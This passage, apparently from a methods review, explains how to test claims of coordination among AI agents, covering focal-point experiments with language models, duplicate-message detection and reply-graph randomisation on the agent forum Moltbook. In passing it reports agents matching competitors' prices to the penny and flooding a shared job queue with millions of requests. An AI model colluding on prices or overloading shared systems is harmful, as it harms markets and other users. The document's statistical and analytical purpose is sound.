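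Some of the highest correlations depend partly on how error is defined. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) defines error as the forecast minus the outcome (0 or 1), and reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 yes-or-no questions. Because two models' errors on a question both include the same outcome, they are correlated even if the forecasts are unrelated. Suppose two forecasters guess independently around 50%, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, on questions that turn out "yes" half the time. Their errors have a correlation of 0.25 / (0.25 + 0.04) = 0.86, although they share neither information nor skill. The models may well have similar blind spots, but a correlation of about 0.8 on this measure does not establish that.

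Pairwise figures are also a poor guide to how often a whole group will agree. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) found that 15 leading models all failed on the same 3.3% of questions in a mixed set. A standard statistical model fitted to their average pairwise correlation predicted 0.11%. To test a claim that a group was unanimous, the analyst should measure how often groups of isolated agents are unanimous, because an estimate based on pairwise agreement could understate that rate thirtyfold.

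### Is agreement without contact a kind of coordination?

One could object that the baseline excludes the coordination it should detect. People can coordinate without communicating, so perhaps 18 agents that choose the same branch name have also coordinated.

The idea goes back to the economist Thomas Schelling. Suppose two people must each name a number from 1 to 100 without communicating, and win a prize only if the numbers match. Only 100 of the 10,000 pairs win, yet people often succeed because they choose numbers that stand out, such as 1, 50 or 100. Schelling called such choices *focal points*. Each player picks one because she expects the other to pick it for the same reason. Game theorists call this tacit coordination.

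Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues (2026), in *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models*, tested whether language models do the same. They used 28 questions from earlier experiments with people in Amsterdam and Nottingham, each with a short list of options, and gave three versions of the instructions:

- *Pick*: choose an option. There is no partner.
- *Guess*: guess which option a partner will choose.
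- *Coordinate*: choose the same option as a partner, who is trying to do the same.

Each model answered each question 90 times, with the options in three different orders. The score is the match probability multiplied by the number of options, so choosing evenly at random gives 1. These are the averages for people and for two families of models:

| | Pick | Guess | Coordinate |
|---|---|---|---|
| People, Amsterdam | 1.12 | 1.27 | 1.85 |
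| Llama models, Amsterdam questions | 2.02 | 1.79 | 2.24 |
| Qwen models, Amsterdam questions | 1.77 | 1.82 | 1.92 |
| People, Nottingham | 1.20 | 1.98 | 2.18 |
| Llama models, Nottingham questions | 2.21 | 2.01 | 2.50 |
| Qwen models, Nottingham questions | 1.99 | 2.11 | 2.14 |

The models scored nearly as high when they had no partner (the "pick" column) as when they had to match one (the "coordinate" column). People scored close to random without a partner, and trying to match one added 0.73 and 0.98 to their scores. It added between 0.15 and 0.29 to the models' scores. Aharon and colleagues conclude that models have a remarkable ability to coordinate without communication. The "coordinate" scores support that conclusion, but the "pick" scores suggest that most of the models' agreement did not depend on trying to match a partner.

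One question offered five prizes: champagne, chocolate, money, nothing or a trophy. Two people chose the same one 29% of the time when they just picked and 87% of the time when they tried to match, mostly by choosing money. The models matched 56% of the time when they just picked and 54% when they tried to match.

If similar tendencies were enough for coordination, copies of one model should always work well together. *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (Hayler, Chirra and colleagues, 2026) tested zero-shot coordination, in which agents have no chance to agree on a plan beforehand. In one game, Alice sees either a cat or a dog, and Bob has to guess which. Alice can turn on a light that Bob sees, or leave it off. A correct guess earns the pair 10 points and a wrong one loses them 10. Alice can also spend 5 points to remove the wall between them, which guarantees a total of 5.

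The light is useful only if both players know what it means, and nothing in the game determines that. Google's Gemini 3 Pro consistently used the light to mean "cat", so it did well with a copy of itself but badly with other models. In one game, OpenAI's GPT-5.2, playing Bob, decided that the natural meaning was "dog".

Most models also failed to coordinate reliably with their own copies. On seven of nine simple tasks, pairs of GPT-5.2 agents and pairs of Grok 4.1 Fast agents failed in between 4% and 53% of games. Some models playing Alice turned on the light whichever animal they saw, so two copies would behave identically as Alice, but Bob would learn nothing from either. Models did worse when told that their partner was an identical copy. GPT-5.2 had removed the wall in about 75% of cases, but once told this, it did so in about 5% and turned on the light in the rest. It acted as if its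 copy would share its idea of the natural signal, which was not reliably true.

The objection is partly right, and the disagreement is largely about what "coordinate" means. When someone reports that agents on a forum are coordinating, they usually mean that what one agent did depended on what another had done. Game theorists also use the word when each player's choice depends only on what she expects the other to do. Two agents that both choose 50 in order to match have coordinated in this second sense, though neither has influenced the other. Agents that would have chosen 50 anyway have not coordinated in either sense. This last description is the likelier one for copies that still tend to match when the payoff rewards being different, as they do in the games of *Do LLMs Beat Nash?*.

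An analyst can test for both kinds. Comparing isolated copies told to "pick" with isolated copies told to "coordinate" shows whether the aim of matching changes their choices. The analyst can then measure the effect of contact by comparing isolated copies with a group given the *same* instructions. If the group was told to match, the isolated copies must be told too, or the analyst will attribute to contact agreement that focal points produced. Agents that play repeatedly can also develop conventions, which require a different test.

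### Why it matters even without a channel

Similar behaviour can do harm whether or not it counts as coordination. In one of Anthropic's experiments, agents managed queues of jobs on a system with limited capacity. With no other way to coordinate, they flooded the system with automatic requests, 30 times a second. In one run, the system accepted 117 of 2.4 million job requests.

Hiring could suffer in a similar way. Kim and colleagues simulated up to 20 firms that each used a randomly chosen language model to rank the same applicants and interviewed the top quarter. With 20 firms, about 20% of applicants got no interview anywhere. If the firms had ranked people at random, the figure would have been 0.75²⁰, or 0.3%. Random ranking is a poor null model here because it predicts too little agreement, since competent recruiters would also agree that some applicants are unsuitable. But if the models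 all underrate the same applicant, every firm can reject that person without the firms ever communicating.

In financial markets, independent mistakes by many traders tend to cancel out, but shared mistakes do not. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026) measures the shared part by removing the part of each trading agent's actions explained by its response to observable market conditions, then correlating the remainders between agents. If the average correlation is ρ, the variance of the agents' average action can't fall below ρ times the variance of a single agent's action, however many agents join. Correlation also reduces the number of independent observations in a data set.

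Agents can interact without exchanging messages, so not every case without messages belongs in this section. Anthropic also had agents sell goods in competition with one another, and they matched prices to the penny after the experimenters removed all direct communication. But the agents could still see a public board of listings, so each could respond to the others' prices, which isolated copies could not have done.

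This distinction affects the remedy. Closing a channel can stop agents from fixing prices through it, but it cannot stop copies from flooding a queue if they would have done so even without communicating. For failures of that kind, Anthropic suggests a central forum where agents can agree on rules, which would add a channel.

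## Counting duplicate messages and finding their source

Repeated text is the easiest kind of agreement to find, because a computer can search millions of messages for it. Finding out why the text repeats is harder. If the same paragraph appears under fifty names, the agents may have copied one another, or one person may own all fifty accounts and post with a script.

### Exact and near-duplicates

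To count exact duplicates, the analyst first normalises the messages, usually by lowercasing them and removing punctuation and extra spaces. A hash function then turns each message into a short code. Identical messages always get the same code, so the analyst can count repeated codes.

Hashing just the start of each message also catches form letters whose senders added a line at the end. *When Models Disagree* (2026), a study of public comments on a proposed regulation, hashed the first 500 characters of each comment and found that 475 of 1,260 came from nine campaign templates. It treated comments under 350 characters as unique, because short texts can match by accident. *The Moltbook Files* (Brach, Beltoft and colleagues, 2026) hashed only the first 200 characters of each post, which could count posts as duplicates when only their openings match.

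Finding near-duplicates requires a measure of similarity. *Jaccard similarity* is the number of distinct words that two messages share, divided by the number of distinct words in both combined. "I helped my human fix a bug today" and "I helped my human write a poem today" share six of their ten distinct words, so their similarity is 0.6.

Comparing every pair of messages is slow, so large studies often use *MinHash*. The program puts all possible words in a random order and records which word of each message comes first in that order. In the example, each of the ten words is equally likely to come first, and the two messages have the same first word only if it is one of the six they share. The chance of a match is therefore 6/10, which equals the Jaccard similarity. With 100 random orders, the share of matches estimates the similarity with a standard error of about 5 percentage points. The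 program can then look up messages with matching first words instead of comparing all pairs.

Comparing embeddings can also catch paraphrases that share few words, but it tends to give high scores to any two messages on the same subject.

### What to divide by

Suppose seven accounts post ten messages. One posts the same advertisement four times, and the other six each post one unique message. Four of the ten messages match at least one other message, so 40% are duplicates. If the first advertisement counts as an original, only three are surplus copies and the figure is 30%. One of the seven distinct texts, or 14%, appears more than once. No account repeated another account's text.

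The gap can be much larger in real data. *DOCKET* (2026) grouped 10.79 million public comments on US regulations into 7.94 million clusters of near-identical text. Only 1.3% of the clusters contain more than one comment, but those clusters hold about 27% of all comments. The 424 largest, with at least 1,000 comments each, hold 20.3%. People also send duplicate messages in large numbers when a campaign supplies the text.

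Counting messages can make the habit of a few accounts look like a trait of the whole population. Cha and Kim (2026), in *Frame Entrepreneurs in an AI Agent Community*, searched Moltbook posts from April and May 2026 for strong claims about AI agents as a group, such as what agents are owed. They found such claims in 11.9% of posts about legal events and 3.0% of posts about no particular event. But only 26 of 227 authors made any strong claim, and two authors made 44% of those claims. Cha and Kim acknowledge that the prompts of a few busy accounts could explain this.

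### How many matches to expect by chance

A similarity threshold means little without an isolated-copy baseline. If isolated copies answer the same posts and one in 10,000 pairs of their messages scores above 0.8, then a threshold of 0.8 has a false-match rate, q, of 0.0001.

That sounds strict. But n messages form n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so the expected number of chance matches is

q × n(n − 1)/2.

| Messages | Pairs | Expected chance matches |
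|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4,950 | 0.5 |
| 1,000 | 499,500 | 50 |
| 10,000 | 49,995,000 | 5,000 |
| 128,906 | 8.3 billion | 831,000 |

The last row uses the message count from Holtz's Moltbook data. Ten times as many messages produce about a hundred times as many chance matches. Isolated copies would produce about 5,000 matching pairs among 10,000 messages, so even a count that large is not by itself evidence of coordination.

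Estimating q takes many isolated messages. Even 200 of them give 19,900 pairs, of which only about two would pass the threshold. The pairs also aren't independent, because one bland message can match hundreds of others, so the number of chance matches varies more from group to group than independence would predict. It is safer to run several isolated groups and measure how much their counts differ.

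### The figures for Moltbook

Holtz hashed the full text of every post and comment from Moltbook's first three and a half days and found that 34.1% were exact duplicates. He does not say whether that figure includes the first copy of each text. He attributes the repetition to a small number of "viral" templates, the most common of which appears 2,623 times. In the version of 12 February 2026, he says that seven templates make up 16.1% of all messages, but the seven counts in his table add up to 9,639, which is 7.5% of messages. Those 9,639 messages would be about 22% of the duplicates, so 16.1% doesn't match their share of duplicates either.

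Among the distinct messages, the mean Jaccard similarity was 0.041, and 0.20% of the sampled pairs scored above 0.5. Holtz infers that agents copied templates word for word instead of adapting them, but the figures do not establish this. At least 84,900 distinct messages remain after removing the duplicates, which makes about 3.6 billion pairs. 0.20% of those is over 7 million pairs, and a single template with about 3,800 reworded versions could account for all of them. The mean is even less informative. If a tenth of the messages were reworded versions of one text, they would form only 1% of the pairs and would hardly raise the mean.

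Holtz also found that word frequencies fall unusually steeply from common words to rarer ones, with an exponent of 1.70, compared with about 1 in ordinary English. He takes this as a sign of formulaic writing, but he included the duplicates, so the exponent is not independent evidence. He leaves open whether Moltbook is a thin imitation of human social life or a different kind of social life.

*Behind the Prompt* (Zerhoudi, Granitzer and colleagues, 2026) covers roughly the same first 12 days as Brach and colleagues' study. *The Moltbook Observatory Archive* (Gautam, Olstad and colleagues, 2026) covers 78 days, ending in mid-April.

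| Study | Period | What it counts | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holtz | First 3.5 days | Posts and comments with the same text | 34.1% |
| *Behind the Prompt* | First 12 days | Posts with the same title and body | 32.9% |
| Brach and colleagues | First 12 days | Posts with the same embedding | About 16% |
| Gautam and colleagues | 78 days | Posts with the same account and title | 14.3% |
| Gautam and colleagues | 78 days | Comments with the same account and text | 18.5% |

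The two studies of the first 12 days report duplication rates that differ by a factor of two, so we can't conclude that duplication halved over time. Differences between their samples may explain some of the gap. If one study counted every copy and the other counted only the copies after the first, that could explain the whole gap only if nearly every duplicated post appeared just twice.

The 78-day figures are narrower because they count duplicates only within a single account. If 10,000 accounts each post the same text once, none of those posts counts as a duplicate.

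*The Platform Is Mostly Not a Platform* (Ayan, 2026) shows how much repetition such a count could miss. Over 61 days, 62.8% of Moltbook's posts were token commands, mostly short lines of code in a fixed format. A program outside Moltbook reads these posts and credits the accounts with cryptocurrency tokens. Only 3.6% of agents posted both commands and ordinary text. Exact matching would miss some of this repetition too, since commands for different tokens or amounts differ by a few characters. The share of commands also depends on the denominator, since they make up only about 10% of posts and comments combined.

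### Where duplicates come from

Some duplicates are created during data collection and never appeared on the site. Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues (2026) found in *Form Without Function* that their crawler had saved 14,225 comments two to four times. *Interaction Theater* (2026) combined three Moltbook data sets, one of which had 290,251 posts but added only 6,702 new ones. An analyst who ignored the message IDs would have counted the other 283,549 as duplicates. Repeats that did appear on the site can come from retries, when a program gets no confirmation and sends its message again. The sign of a retry is the same account posting the same text in the same place, usually within a short time.

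Language models sometimes get stuck on a phrase and repeat it within a single message, which is called a text loop. Holtz found one four-word sentence whose word pairs appear about 81,000 times. A few very long messages could account for all of these, so the count does not reliably indicate how many agents wrote the sentence. Holtz could not rule out deliberate spam.

Spam usually promotes something, so links, wallet addresses and requests for votes help identify it. Two of Holtz's seven most common messages advertise the same Trump-themed coin, and together they appear 2,765 times. Li found 118 identical posts offering to trade upvotes.

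Duplicate text that comes from a shared instruction file should appear among agents with different owners and change when the file changes. *Form Without Function* tested this with archived copies of Moltbook's instructions. Every example of how to post used the community m/general, which received 63.4% of the posts. On 14 February, the instructions added a rule against promoting cryptocurrency there, and the number of cryptocurrency posts in m/general fell by 83%. But their share of posts there fell only from 40.5% to 35.7%, which implies that the number of other posts fell by about 79%. The new rule can therefore explain little of the drop.

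An operator with many accounts may leave several traces. *Agents in the Wild* (2026) looked for four among 27,270 Moltbook agents:

- the same text under different names
- activity in the same ten-minute windows
- names that differ only by a number
- agents that comment on their own posts.

It found at least one of these traces in 13.7% of agents, but three or more in only 20 agents. One trace alone is weak evidence. For example, the same token command appeared 2,411 times under 136 names. One person may own all 136 accounts, or 136 people may have told their agents to use the same token format. An agent can also comment on its own posts without having a second account.

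Ownership records don't settle whether one person runs many agents either, because one person can open many accounts on the social network X. *Form Without Function* found 106,916 owner accounts on X, only eight of which had more than one agent, and concludes that there were no bot farms. However, about 71% of the owner accounts had no biography and still used the default picture. In Li's data, 6.7% of owners had a handle made of five letters and eight digits, a pattern typical of automatic registration.

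Of these sources, only copying from another agent is influence. It requires *exposure*, meaning that the second agent was shown the first agent's text before posting its own. An earlier timestamp does not establish exposure, since the second agent may never have opened the page. Exposed agents might also have posted the text anyway, so estimating copying requires a base rate from similar agents that never saw it. If 40 of 1,000 exposed agents posted the text and 38 of 1,000 similar unexposed agents did too, copying probably explains only about two of the 40 posts.

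*Behind the Prompt* shows how a measure of spread can leave out this comparison. It treats mentions of a tool or technique as an infection that passes between communities, and calculates the average number of new infections from each case as

R₀ = 1/(1 − f),

where f is the share of agents that mentioned it, among those that mentioned any of the tools studied. The results range from 1.26 to 3.53, and a value above 1 normally means that an infection is spreading. But as the paper acknowledges, this formula gives a value above 1 whenever any agent mentions the tool. It would do so even if the agents had never met.

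The study therefore also shuffled the times of the mentions. Mentions of harmless and dual-use tools were more clustered in time than expected by chance, but mentions of risky tools were not (p = 0.993). The paper acknowledges that agents with similar prompts could have produced even the clustered mentions independently.

### How much did people direct?

Operators can also direct agents without producing duplicates, so Li looked at timing, taking regular posting as a sign of autonomy and irregular posting as a sign of human influence. This test could classify only 18% of authors, because the rest had posted fewer than five times. The labels had no clear relation to the wording of the posts or the owners' profiles, and Li had no posts of known origin to check them against.

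The test can easily misjudge an agent that nobody is directing. Suppose an agent wakes every four hours and posts with probability p each time. The standard deviation of the gaps between its posts, divided by their mean, is then √(1 − p). This ratio is below 0.5, Li's limit for autonomous agents, only if the agent posts on more than three-quarters of its wake-ups. An agent that posts half the time has a ratio of 0.71, which Li treats as ambiguous.

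The outage in early February could cause worse errors. It lasted about 68 hours according to the paper's timestamps, though Li calls it a 44-hour outage. An agent that posts exactly every four hours, except when the site is down, might have a record of 20 four-hour gaps and one 68-hour gap. Its ratio would be 1.9, and the test would label it human-influenced even though its schedule is perfectly regular. In describing the method, Li mentions removing only gaps shorter than one second.

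This also weakens the main check on the labels. Li reports that 87.7% of the authors who posted in the first six hours after the restart were irregular, compared with 36.9% overall. But authors who returned so soon had probably posted before the outage too, so their records would contain the long gap, unlike those of authors who joined later. The baseline is also unclear, since the paper elsewhere gives the share of irregular authors as 54.8%.

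Moltbook changed its instructions during Li's study as well. According to *Form Without Function*, Moltbook told agents on 5 February to check the site every 30 minutes instead of every four hours. An agent that followed each version in turn could look irregular.

*Form Without Function* also examined the 100 most active agents that were still posting or commenting near the end of its 40 days. It classed the timing of 99 of them as irregular, although they were plainly automated. The busiest took 58,995 actions, with a median gap of 0.012 seconds between actions. These figures include comments, which Li left out, but they show that a script working in bursts can produce irregular timing. A script may still carry out a person's instructions, so automated posting isn't necessarily autonomous.

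Li's best evidence of human direction is the four accounts that wrote about a third of the comments. Of their comments with usable timestamps, 99.8% came on 5 February, and between 97% and 99% of the posts they targeted had fewer than ten upvotes. Their share of comments then fell from 32.1% to 0.5%. The typical gap between these accounts' comments was 12 seconds, although they commented about 12 minutes after a post appeared, on average. That delay makes the short gap harder to explain as the result of independent bots watching the same feed.

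The evidence about the viral themes is much weaker. Li searched for the first author to mention each of six themes, including consciousness, the crustacean religion and hostility to humans. Only four of these authors could be classified, three as irregular and one as ambiguous. Li concludes that the viral stories were overwhelmingly human-driven. But about 55% of all classified authors were irregular. Four authors drawn at random would include at least three irregular ones 39% of the time and no regular ones 51% of the time. So this result would be unsurprising even if timing had nothing to do with who started a theme.

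Li also points out that the themes became rarer after the outage, when owners had to reconnect their agents. Posts hostile to humans fell from 0.43% to 0.06% of posts, and mentions of consciousness fell from 10.2% to 4.0%. But "my human", which Li attributes to the instruction file, fell more steeply than mentions of consciousness, from 17.2% to 4.4%. We therefore can't tell from a decline whether people planted a theme or the platform suggested it. The shares could also have fallen because other kinds of posts increased. Ayan counted 356,484 token commands on 9 February alone, more than all the posts in Li's two-week data set, which Li describes as complete.

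*Behind the Prompt* argues that nobody can tell from the public record whether a person directed a particular post. An owner could have privately told an agent to write anything it might write by itself, and the post's text, timing and votes would be the same. The paper allows a partial exception when an agent responds to a news event faster than a person could write and send an instruction, because the agent then probably acted alone. A slower response doesn't show whether a person was involved.

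Given this argument, we can't be certain which explanation is right, but some posts can still be much more likely under one than the other. The question would be easier to answer if a platform disclosed its agents' prompts.

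## Testing a reply graph against randomised graphs

Agents that divide up work or make a shared choice usually have to reply to one another, so the record of who replied to whom may also contain evidence of coordination. Analysts turn this record into a reply graph, compare it with randomised versions, and often conclude that it is not random. How strongly this supports a claim of coordination depends on how they drew the arrows and which features of the original graph the randomised versions preserve.

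### Drawing the arrows

Suppose B writes a post, A comments on it, and B answers A's comment. If each arrow runs from the author of a reply to the author of the message being answered, the graph contains A → B and B → A. If each arrow instead points to the author of the original post, B's answer becomes an arrow from B to B. Analysts normally drop self-replies, which leaves only A → B and makes the exchange look one-sided.

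This choice has a large effect on *reciprocity*, the share of arrows that are returned. Holtz's graph of Moltbook has 70,145 arrows between 63,246 pairs of agents. The difference, 6,899, is the number of pairs with arrows in both directions. Each such pair has two returned arrows, so reciprocity is

2 × 6,899 / 70,145 = 19.7%.

Price, AlMuhanna and colleagues (2026), in *Let There Be Claws*, used only top-level comments, which answer a post directly, and found a reciprocity of 1.0%. Two studies of longer periods also found low figures:

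| Study | Period | Arrow points to | Arrows | Reciprocity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Holtz | First 3.5 days | Author of the message answered | 70,145 | 19.7% |
| Price and colleagues | First 12 days | Author of the post | 109,032 | 1.0% |
| Zerhoudi and colleagues | 40 days | Not specified | 1,151,825 | 3.3% |
| Ayan | 60 days | Author of the post | 1.19 million | 2.7% |

Ayan describes his figure as an order of magnitude below Holtz's. Different rules for drawing the graphs are a likelier explanation than a change in the agents. Ayan's weekly figures stay close to 2.7% throughout, and Price and colleagues' daily graphs for 30 January to 3 February, which overlap with Holtz's data, have a median reciprocity of 0.57%. In Holtz's data, comments received about 0.07 replies each, or roughly 8,000 in total. These replies alone could account for all 6,899 mutual pairs, and a graph whose arrows all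 point to the post's author would lose most of those pairs.

A self-reply is an arrow from an agent to itself, which makes it its own reverse, so a program that doesn't exclude self-replies will count them as returned. If 500 of 10,000 arrows are returned, adding 500 self-replies raises the measured reciprocity from 5% to about 9.5%.

Duplicate messages matter less. Ten copies sent to the same agent make only one arrow, but copies sent to many agents add arrows that those agents probably don't return. If one account had posted Holtz's most common message, which appears 2,623 times, under the posts of 2,623 different agents, removing those arrows would raise reciprocity only from 19.7% to 20.4%.

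A short time window can split an exchange. If A replies to B on Monday and B replies to A on Wednesday, neither day's graph has a returned arrow, but the week's graph has two. Missing comments can also hide returned arrows. Moltbook gave Price and colleagues at most 100 comments per post, and the crawler that Zerhoudi and colleagues used collected only some of the nested replies on most posts.

### Which measures bear on conversation

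*Thread depth* is a message's distance from the original post. A comment on the post has depth 1, and a reply to that comment has depth 2. Deep threads are fairly direct evidence of conversation, though one agent can build a deep thread by replying to itself.

Moltbook's threads are shallow. Holtz found a mean depth of 1.07, and 93.5% of comments received no reply. *Do Agents Repair When Challenged -- or Just Reply?* (2026) matched five Moltbook communities with similar ones on Reddit. On average, 66.3% of the Reddit comments answered another comment, compared with 6.4% on Moltbook.

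Thread depth needs a baseline too, because a thread with only one comment cannot be deep. Zerhoudi and colleagues found that 85.6% of threads were flat, meaning that every comment answered the post, while De Marzo and colleagues found that only 13.2% of threads with at least 25 comments were flat. Large threads would rarely be flat even if agents were no more inclined to converse in them. If every comment after the first had a 6.6% chance of answering another comment, which is the overall share in Ayan's data, then 0.934²⁴, or about 19%, of threads with 25 comments would be flat, and the share would be smaller for longer threads.

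*Clustering* measures how often an agent's neighbours are also linked to each other. Global clustering is three times the number of triangles divided by the number of connected triples, where a connected triple is an agent with two of its neighbours. Mean local clustering is the share of pairs of an agent's neighbours that are linked, averaged over all agents. In Holtz's graph, global clustering is 0.043 and mean local clustering is 0.470.

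Unequal activity can produce such a gap. Suppose two very active agents have replied to each other, and each has also replied to the same 300 quiet agents, which have no other links. Every quiet agent then has a local clustering of 1, because its only two neighbours are linked. This is true even if no three agents ever took part in the same conversation.

*Degree assortativity* is the correlation between the degrees (numbers of links) of linked agents. It is −0.210 in Holtz's graph, so busy agents tend to be linked to quiet ones. Holtz interprets this as broadcasting, but the correlation tends to be negative anyway when a few agents have most of the links, because those agents soon run out of other busy agents to link to.

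Reciprocity is more directly related to conversation than clustering or assortativity are, but it too is affected by how active the agents are. An agent that replies to half the forum will sometimes reply to an agent that has replied to it, even if it never noticed the earlier reply.

### Randomising the arrows

Degree-preserving randomisation removes the choice of partners but keeps the number of arrows that each agent sends (its out-degree) and receives (its in-degree):

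1. Pick two arrows at random, such as A → B and C → D.
2. Swap their targets, which gives A → D and C → B.
3. Undo the swap if it creates a self-reply or an arrow that already exists.
4. Repeat until the statistic settles around a stable value.
5. Record the statistic, then produce many more randomised graphs in the same way and calculate the p-value as in any permutation test.

The number of swaps should grow with the number of arrows. In *Reciprocity of Networks with Degree Correlations and Arbitrary Degree Sequences*, Zamora-López, Zlatić and colleagues (2007) used a similar method and found that reciprocity settled after two steps per arrow. They used four to be safe.

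The *configuration model*, an alternative to swaps, cuts every link in half and joins the halves at random, which can create self-loops and double links. *Testing Central Structure for Complex Networks* (2026) points out that deleting the loops and merging the double links preserves the degrees only approximately, whereas swaps preserve them exactly.

Analysts can also estimate the result without any swaps. If a graph has L arrows, the probability of an arrow from i to j is roughly outᵢ × inⱼ / L. Multiplying this by the probability of an arrow from j to i, adding up over all pairs and dividing by L gives

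expected reciprocity ≈ (Σ inᵢ × outᵢ)² / L³.

Zamora-López and colleagues derived this formula and found that it agreed well with the averages of rewired networks.

An example graph has six agents and eight arrows: A → B, B → A, A → C, C → A, B → D, D → E, E → F and F → B. Four arrows are returned, so reciprocity is 50%. Placing the eight arrows uniformly at random would give about 24%, because for any one arrow, the other seven would fill seven of the 29 remaining positions. Agents A and B each send two arrows and receive two, while the other four each send one and receive one. The sum in the formula is 4 + 4 + 1 + 1 + 1 + 1 = 12, so the expected reciprocity is 12² / 8³, or 28%.

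This graph is small enough to check against all 420 graphs with the same in-degrees and out-degrees. Their average reciprocity is 31%, so the formula's estimate is slightly too low. Of the 420, 150 have a reciprocity of 50% or more, which gives a p-value of 36%. The number of links each agent sends and receives could therefore easily explain a reciprocity of 50%.

The formula fails when a few agents are very active. Suppose a hub exchanges replies with ten agents who never reply to one another. There are 20 arrows, and the sum is 10 × 10 + 10 × 1 = 110, so the formula predicts a reciprocity of 110² / 20³, or 151%. The true value is 100%. The hub sends ten arrows and has only ten possible recipients, so no other graph has these degrees, and perfect reciprocity here is not evidence of a preference.

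The error comes from treating outᵢ × inⱼ / L as a probability when it can be greater than 1. In Price and colleagues' graph, the busiest commenter replied to 3,473 agents, and the most popular author received comments from 423. The formula gives 3,473 × 423 / 109,032, or about 13.5, expected arrows from one to the other, but there can be at most one. *Complex Networks and Symmetry II* (2010) describes a model that avoids this by giving each arrow a probability of xᵢyⱼ / (1 + xᵢyⱼ), which is always below 1. Fitting x and y makes each agent's expected in-degree and out-degree match the observed values. For most reply graphs, running the swaps is simpler.

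### Three baselines for Holtz's graph

Holtz's graph has 5,981 agents and 70,145 arrows, which is 0.20% of the 5,981 × 5,980 possible arrows. This share is the graph's *density*. A uniformly random graph with the same number of agents and arrows would have a reciprocity of almost exactly 0.20%, and the observed 19.7% is about 100 times higher. This rules out uniform choice of partners, but there was already no reason to expect that, since some agents comment constantly and others never do.

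Holtz also compares his figure with the 30% to 70% found in some human social networks. This comparison tests whether agents behave like people, and it is fair only if the figures measure similar links over similar periods. For example, Zerhoudi and colleagues cite a reciprocity of 22% for Twitter, but that figure counts follows, which take one click and last until someone cancels them. Holtz's agents had at most three and a half days to return a reply, and about half of the comments came on a single day.

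Neither comparison shows whether agents return replies more often than their activity predicts. On average, Holtz's agents sent 11.7 arrows and received 11.7. If the number an agent sent were unrelated to the number it received, the product of the two would average about 137, and the formula would predict a reciprocity of 0.2%, the same as the density. If the product averaged about 1,380, ten times as much, the formula would predict 19.7%.

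That is possible in principle. The median agent had replied to only one other, so a small number of busy agents sent most of the arrows. About 19 agents that had each replied to 1,000 others and received replies from 400 would be enough to raise the average product to 1,380. But the formula would then give 1,000 × 400 / 70,145, or 5.7, arrows from one such agent to another, so its prediction would be far too high. Settling the question requires a degree-preserving randomisation of the actual graph.

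Among real networks, degrees explain little of the reciprocity in links between Spanish Wikipedia pages but most of it in world trade. For the Wikipedia links, Zamora-López and colleagues report a density of 0.04%, a reciprocity of 0.56% predicted from the degrees, and an observed reciprocity of 35%. For world trade in 2000, the corresponding figures are 56%, 81% and 98%.

### Moltbook against rewired graphs

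Hou and Ji (2026), in *Structural Divergence Between AI-Agent and Human Social Networks in Moltbook*, tested a reply graph against a degree-preserving null model. They downloaded the posts available on 2 February and drew an arrow from each commenter to the author of the post or comment they answered, leaving out self-replies. The graph has 17,417 agents and 161,320 arrows. They rewired it repeatedly, keeping every agent's in-degree and out-degree, and divided the difference between a statistic's real value and its rewired average by the standard deviation of the rewired values. They do not state how many rewired graphs they made.

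Clustering was substantially higher in the reply graph than in the rewired graphs, and assortativity was more negative, so unequal activity does not fully explain either. Modularity, which measures how far links fall inside groups, was also higher. The share of agents in the largest connected part of the graph was about the same, so the degrees alone could account for it.

Hou and Ji also compared Moltbook with human networks, using figures from earlier publications. Moltbook had about as many links as a human network of its size. The top 10% of agents received nearly half of the incoming links. Assortativity was negative, and clustering was higher than in almost all the human networks. The clustering result depends on which measure they used. They call it "average" clustering but give the formula for global clustering, and the two differ by a factor of eleven in Holtz's graph.

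Finally, Hou and Ji compared groups of three agents in the Moltbook graph with those in the rewired graphs. Three agents can be connected by arrows in 16 patterns, from no arrows to arrows in both directions between every pair. They found more groups with no arrows than in the rewired graphs, and fewer of nearly every other pattern, including chains, triangles and patterns with returned arrows. They conclude that Moltbook suppresses mutual interaction.

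This result is hard to reconcile with the null model. An agent that has replied to five others belongs to ten groups of three in which it has replied to both other members. Rewiring keeps its out-degree at five, so there are still ten of these forks. If one three-agent pattern containing a fork becomes rarer, another must become more common, so the real graph cannot have fewer of every such pattern than the randomised graphs. The shortage of triangles also conflicts with the high clustering.

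Sampling could explain both problems. To save time, Hou and Ji counted the patterns among 5,000 randomly chosen agents. A sample that size contains only about 8% of the arrows on average, and the share depends heavily on which busy agents it includes. If the real sample happened to contain fewer arrows than the rewired ones, nearly every connected pattern would look scarce. A better test would compare the reciprocity of the whole graph with that of each rewired graph. The finding that reciprocity is lower than in human networks does not depend on these samples.

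A claim that patterns of three show more than pairwise effects also needs a stricter null model. A graph with many mutual links will contain many groups of three with mutual links, even if third parties make no difference. *A Scalable Null Model for Directed Graphs Matching All Degree Distributions* (2012) therefore describes a null model that also matches how many mutual links the nodes have.

In *Weaker Coherence, Weaker Reciprocity*, Di Ciocco, Díaz Celauro and colleagues (2026) counted the same patterns over Moltbook's first six months and compared them with Reddit's in the first half of 2008, shortly after Reddit let users create communities. The pattern in which one account comments on two others, who don't comment on it or on each other, was much more common on Moltbook. Most other patterns, including those in which accounts comment on each other, were more common on Reddit. Di Ciocco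 and colleagues conclude that Moltbook's agents broadcast instead of exchanging ideas.

The comparison with Reddit did not include degree-preserving random graphs, so the difference in these patterns could come largely from a few busy accounts. An agent that has replied to k others creates k(k − 1)/2 forks, so the busiest commenter in Price and colleagues' data would alone create about six million. The comparison shows that the two sites have different reply graphs, but not that a typical agent is less inclined than a typical Reddit user to return a reply.

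### Structure without coordination

Topic boards alone can make a reply graph differ clearly from its rewired versions, without any coordination. Suppose that 1,000 agents each reply to ten others. If they choose at random from the whole site, about 1% of arrows are returned. If they are instead divided among 20 boards of 50, and each replies to ten random agents on its own board, the chance that an arrow is returned rises to 10/49, or about 20%. A degree-preserving null model ignores the boards and still predicts about 1%, so the test would decisively reject it even though every agent chose at random within its board.

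Boards probably matter less on Moltbook, where most posts go to m/general, and timing may matter more. In Holtz's data, the median time from a post to its first comment was 24 seconds, so agents active in the same minutes are far more likely to answer each other than agents active on different days. A feed that shows everyone the same popular posts also directs many replies to the same few authors. Degree-preserving randomisation keeps the number of replies those authors receive but doesn't account for who was online to see the posts.

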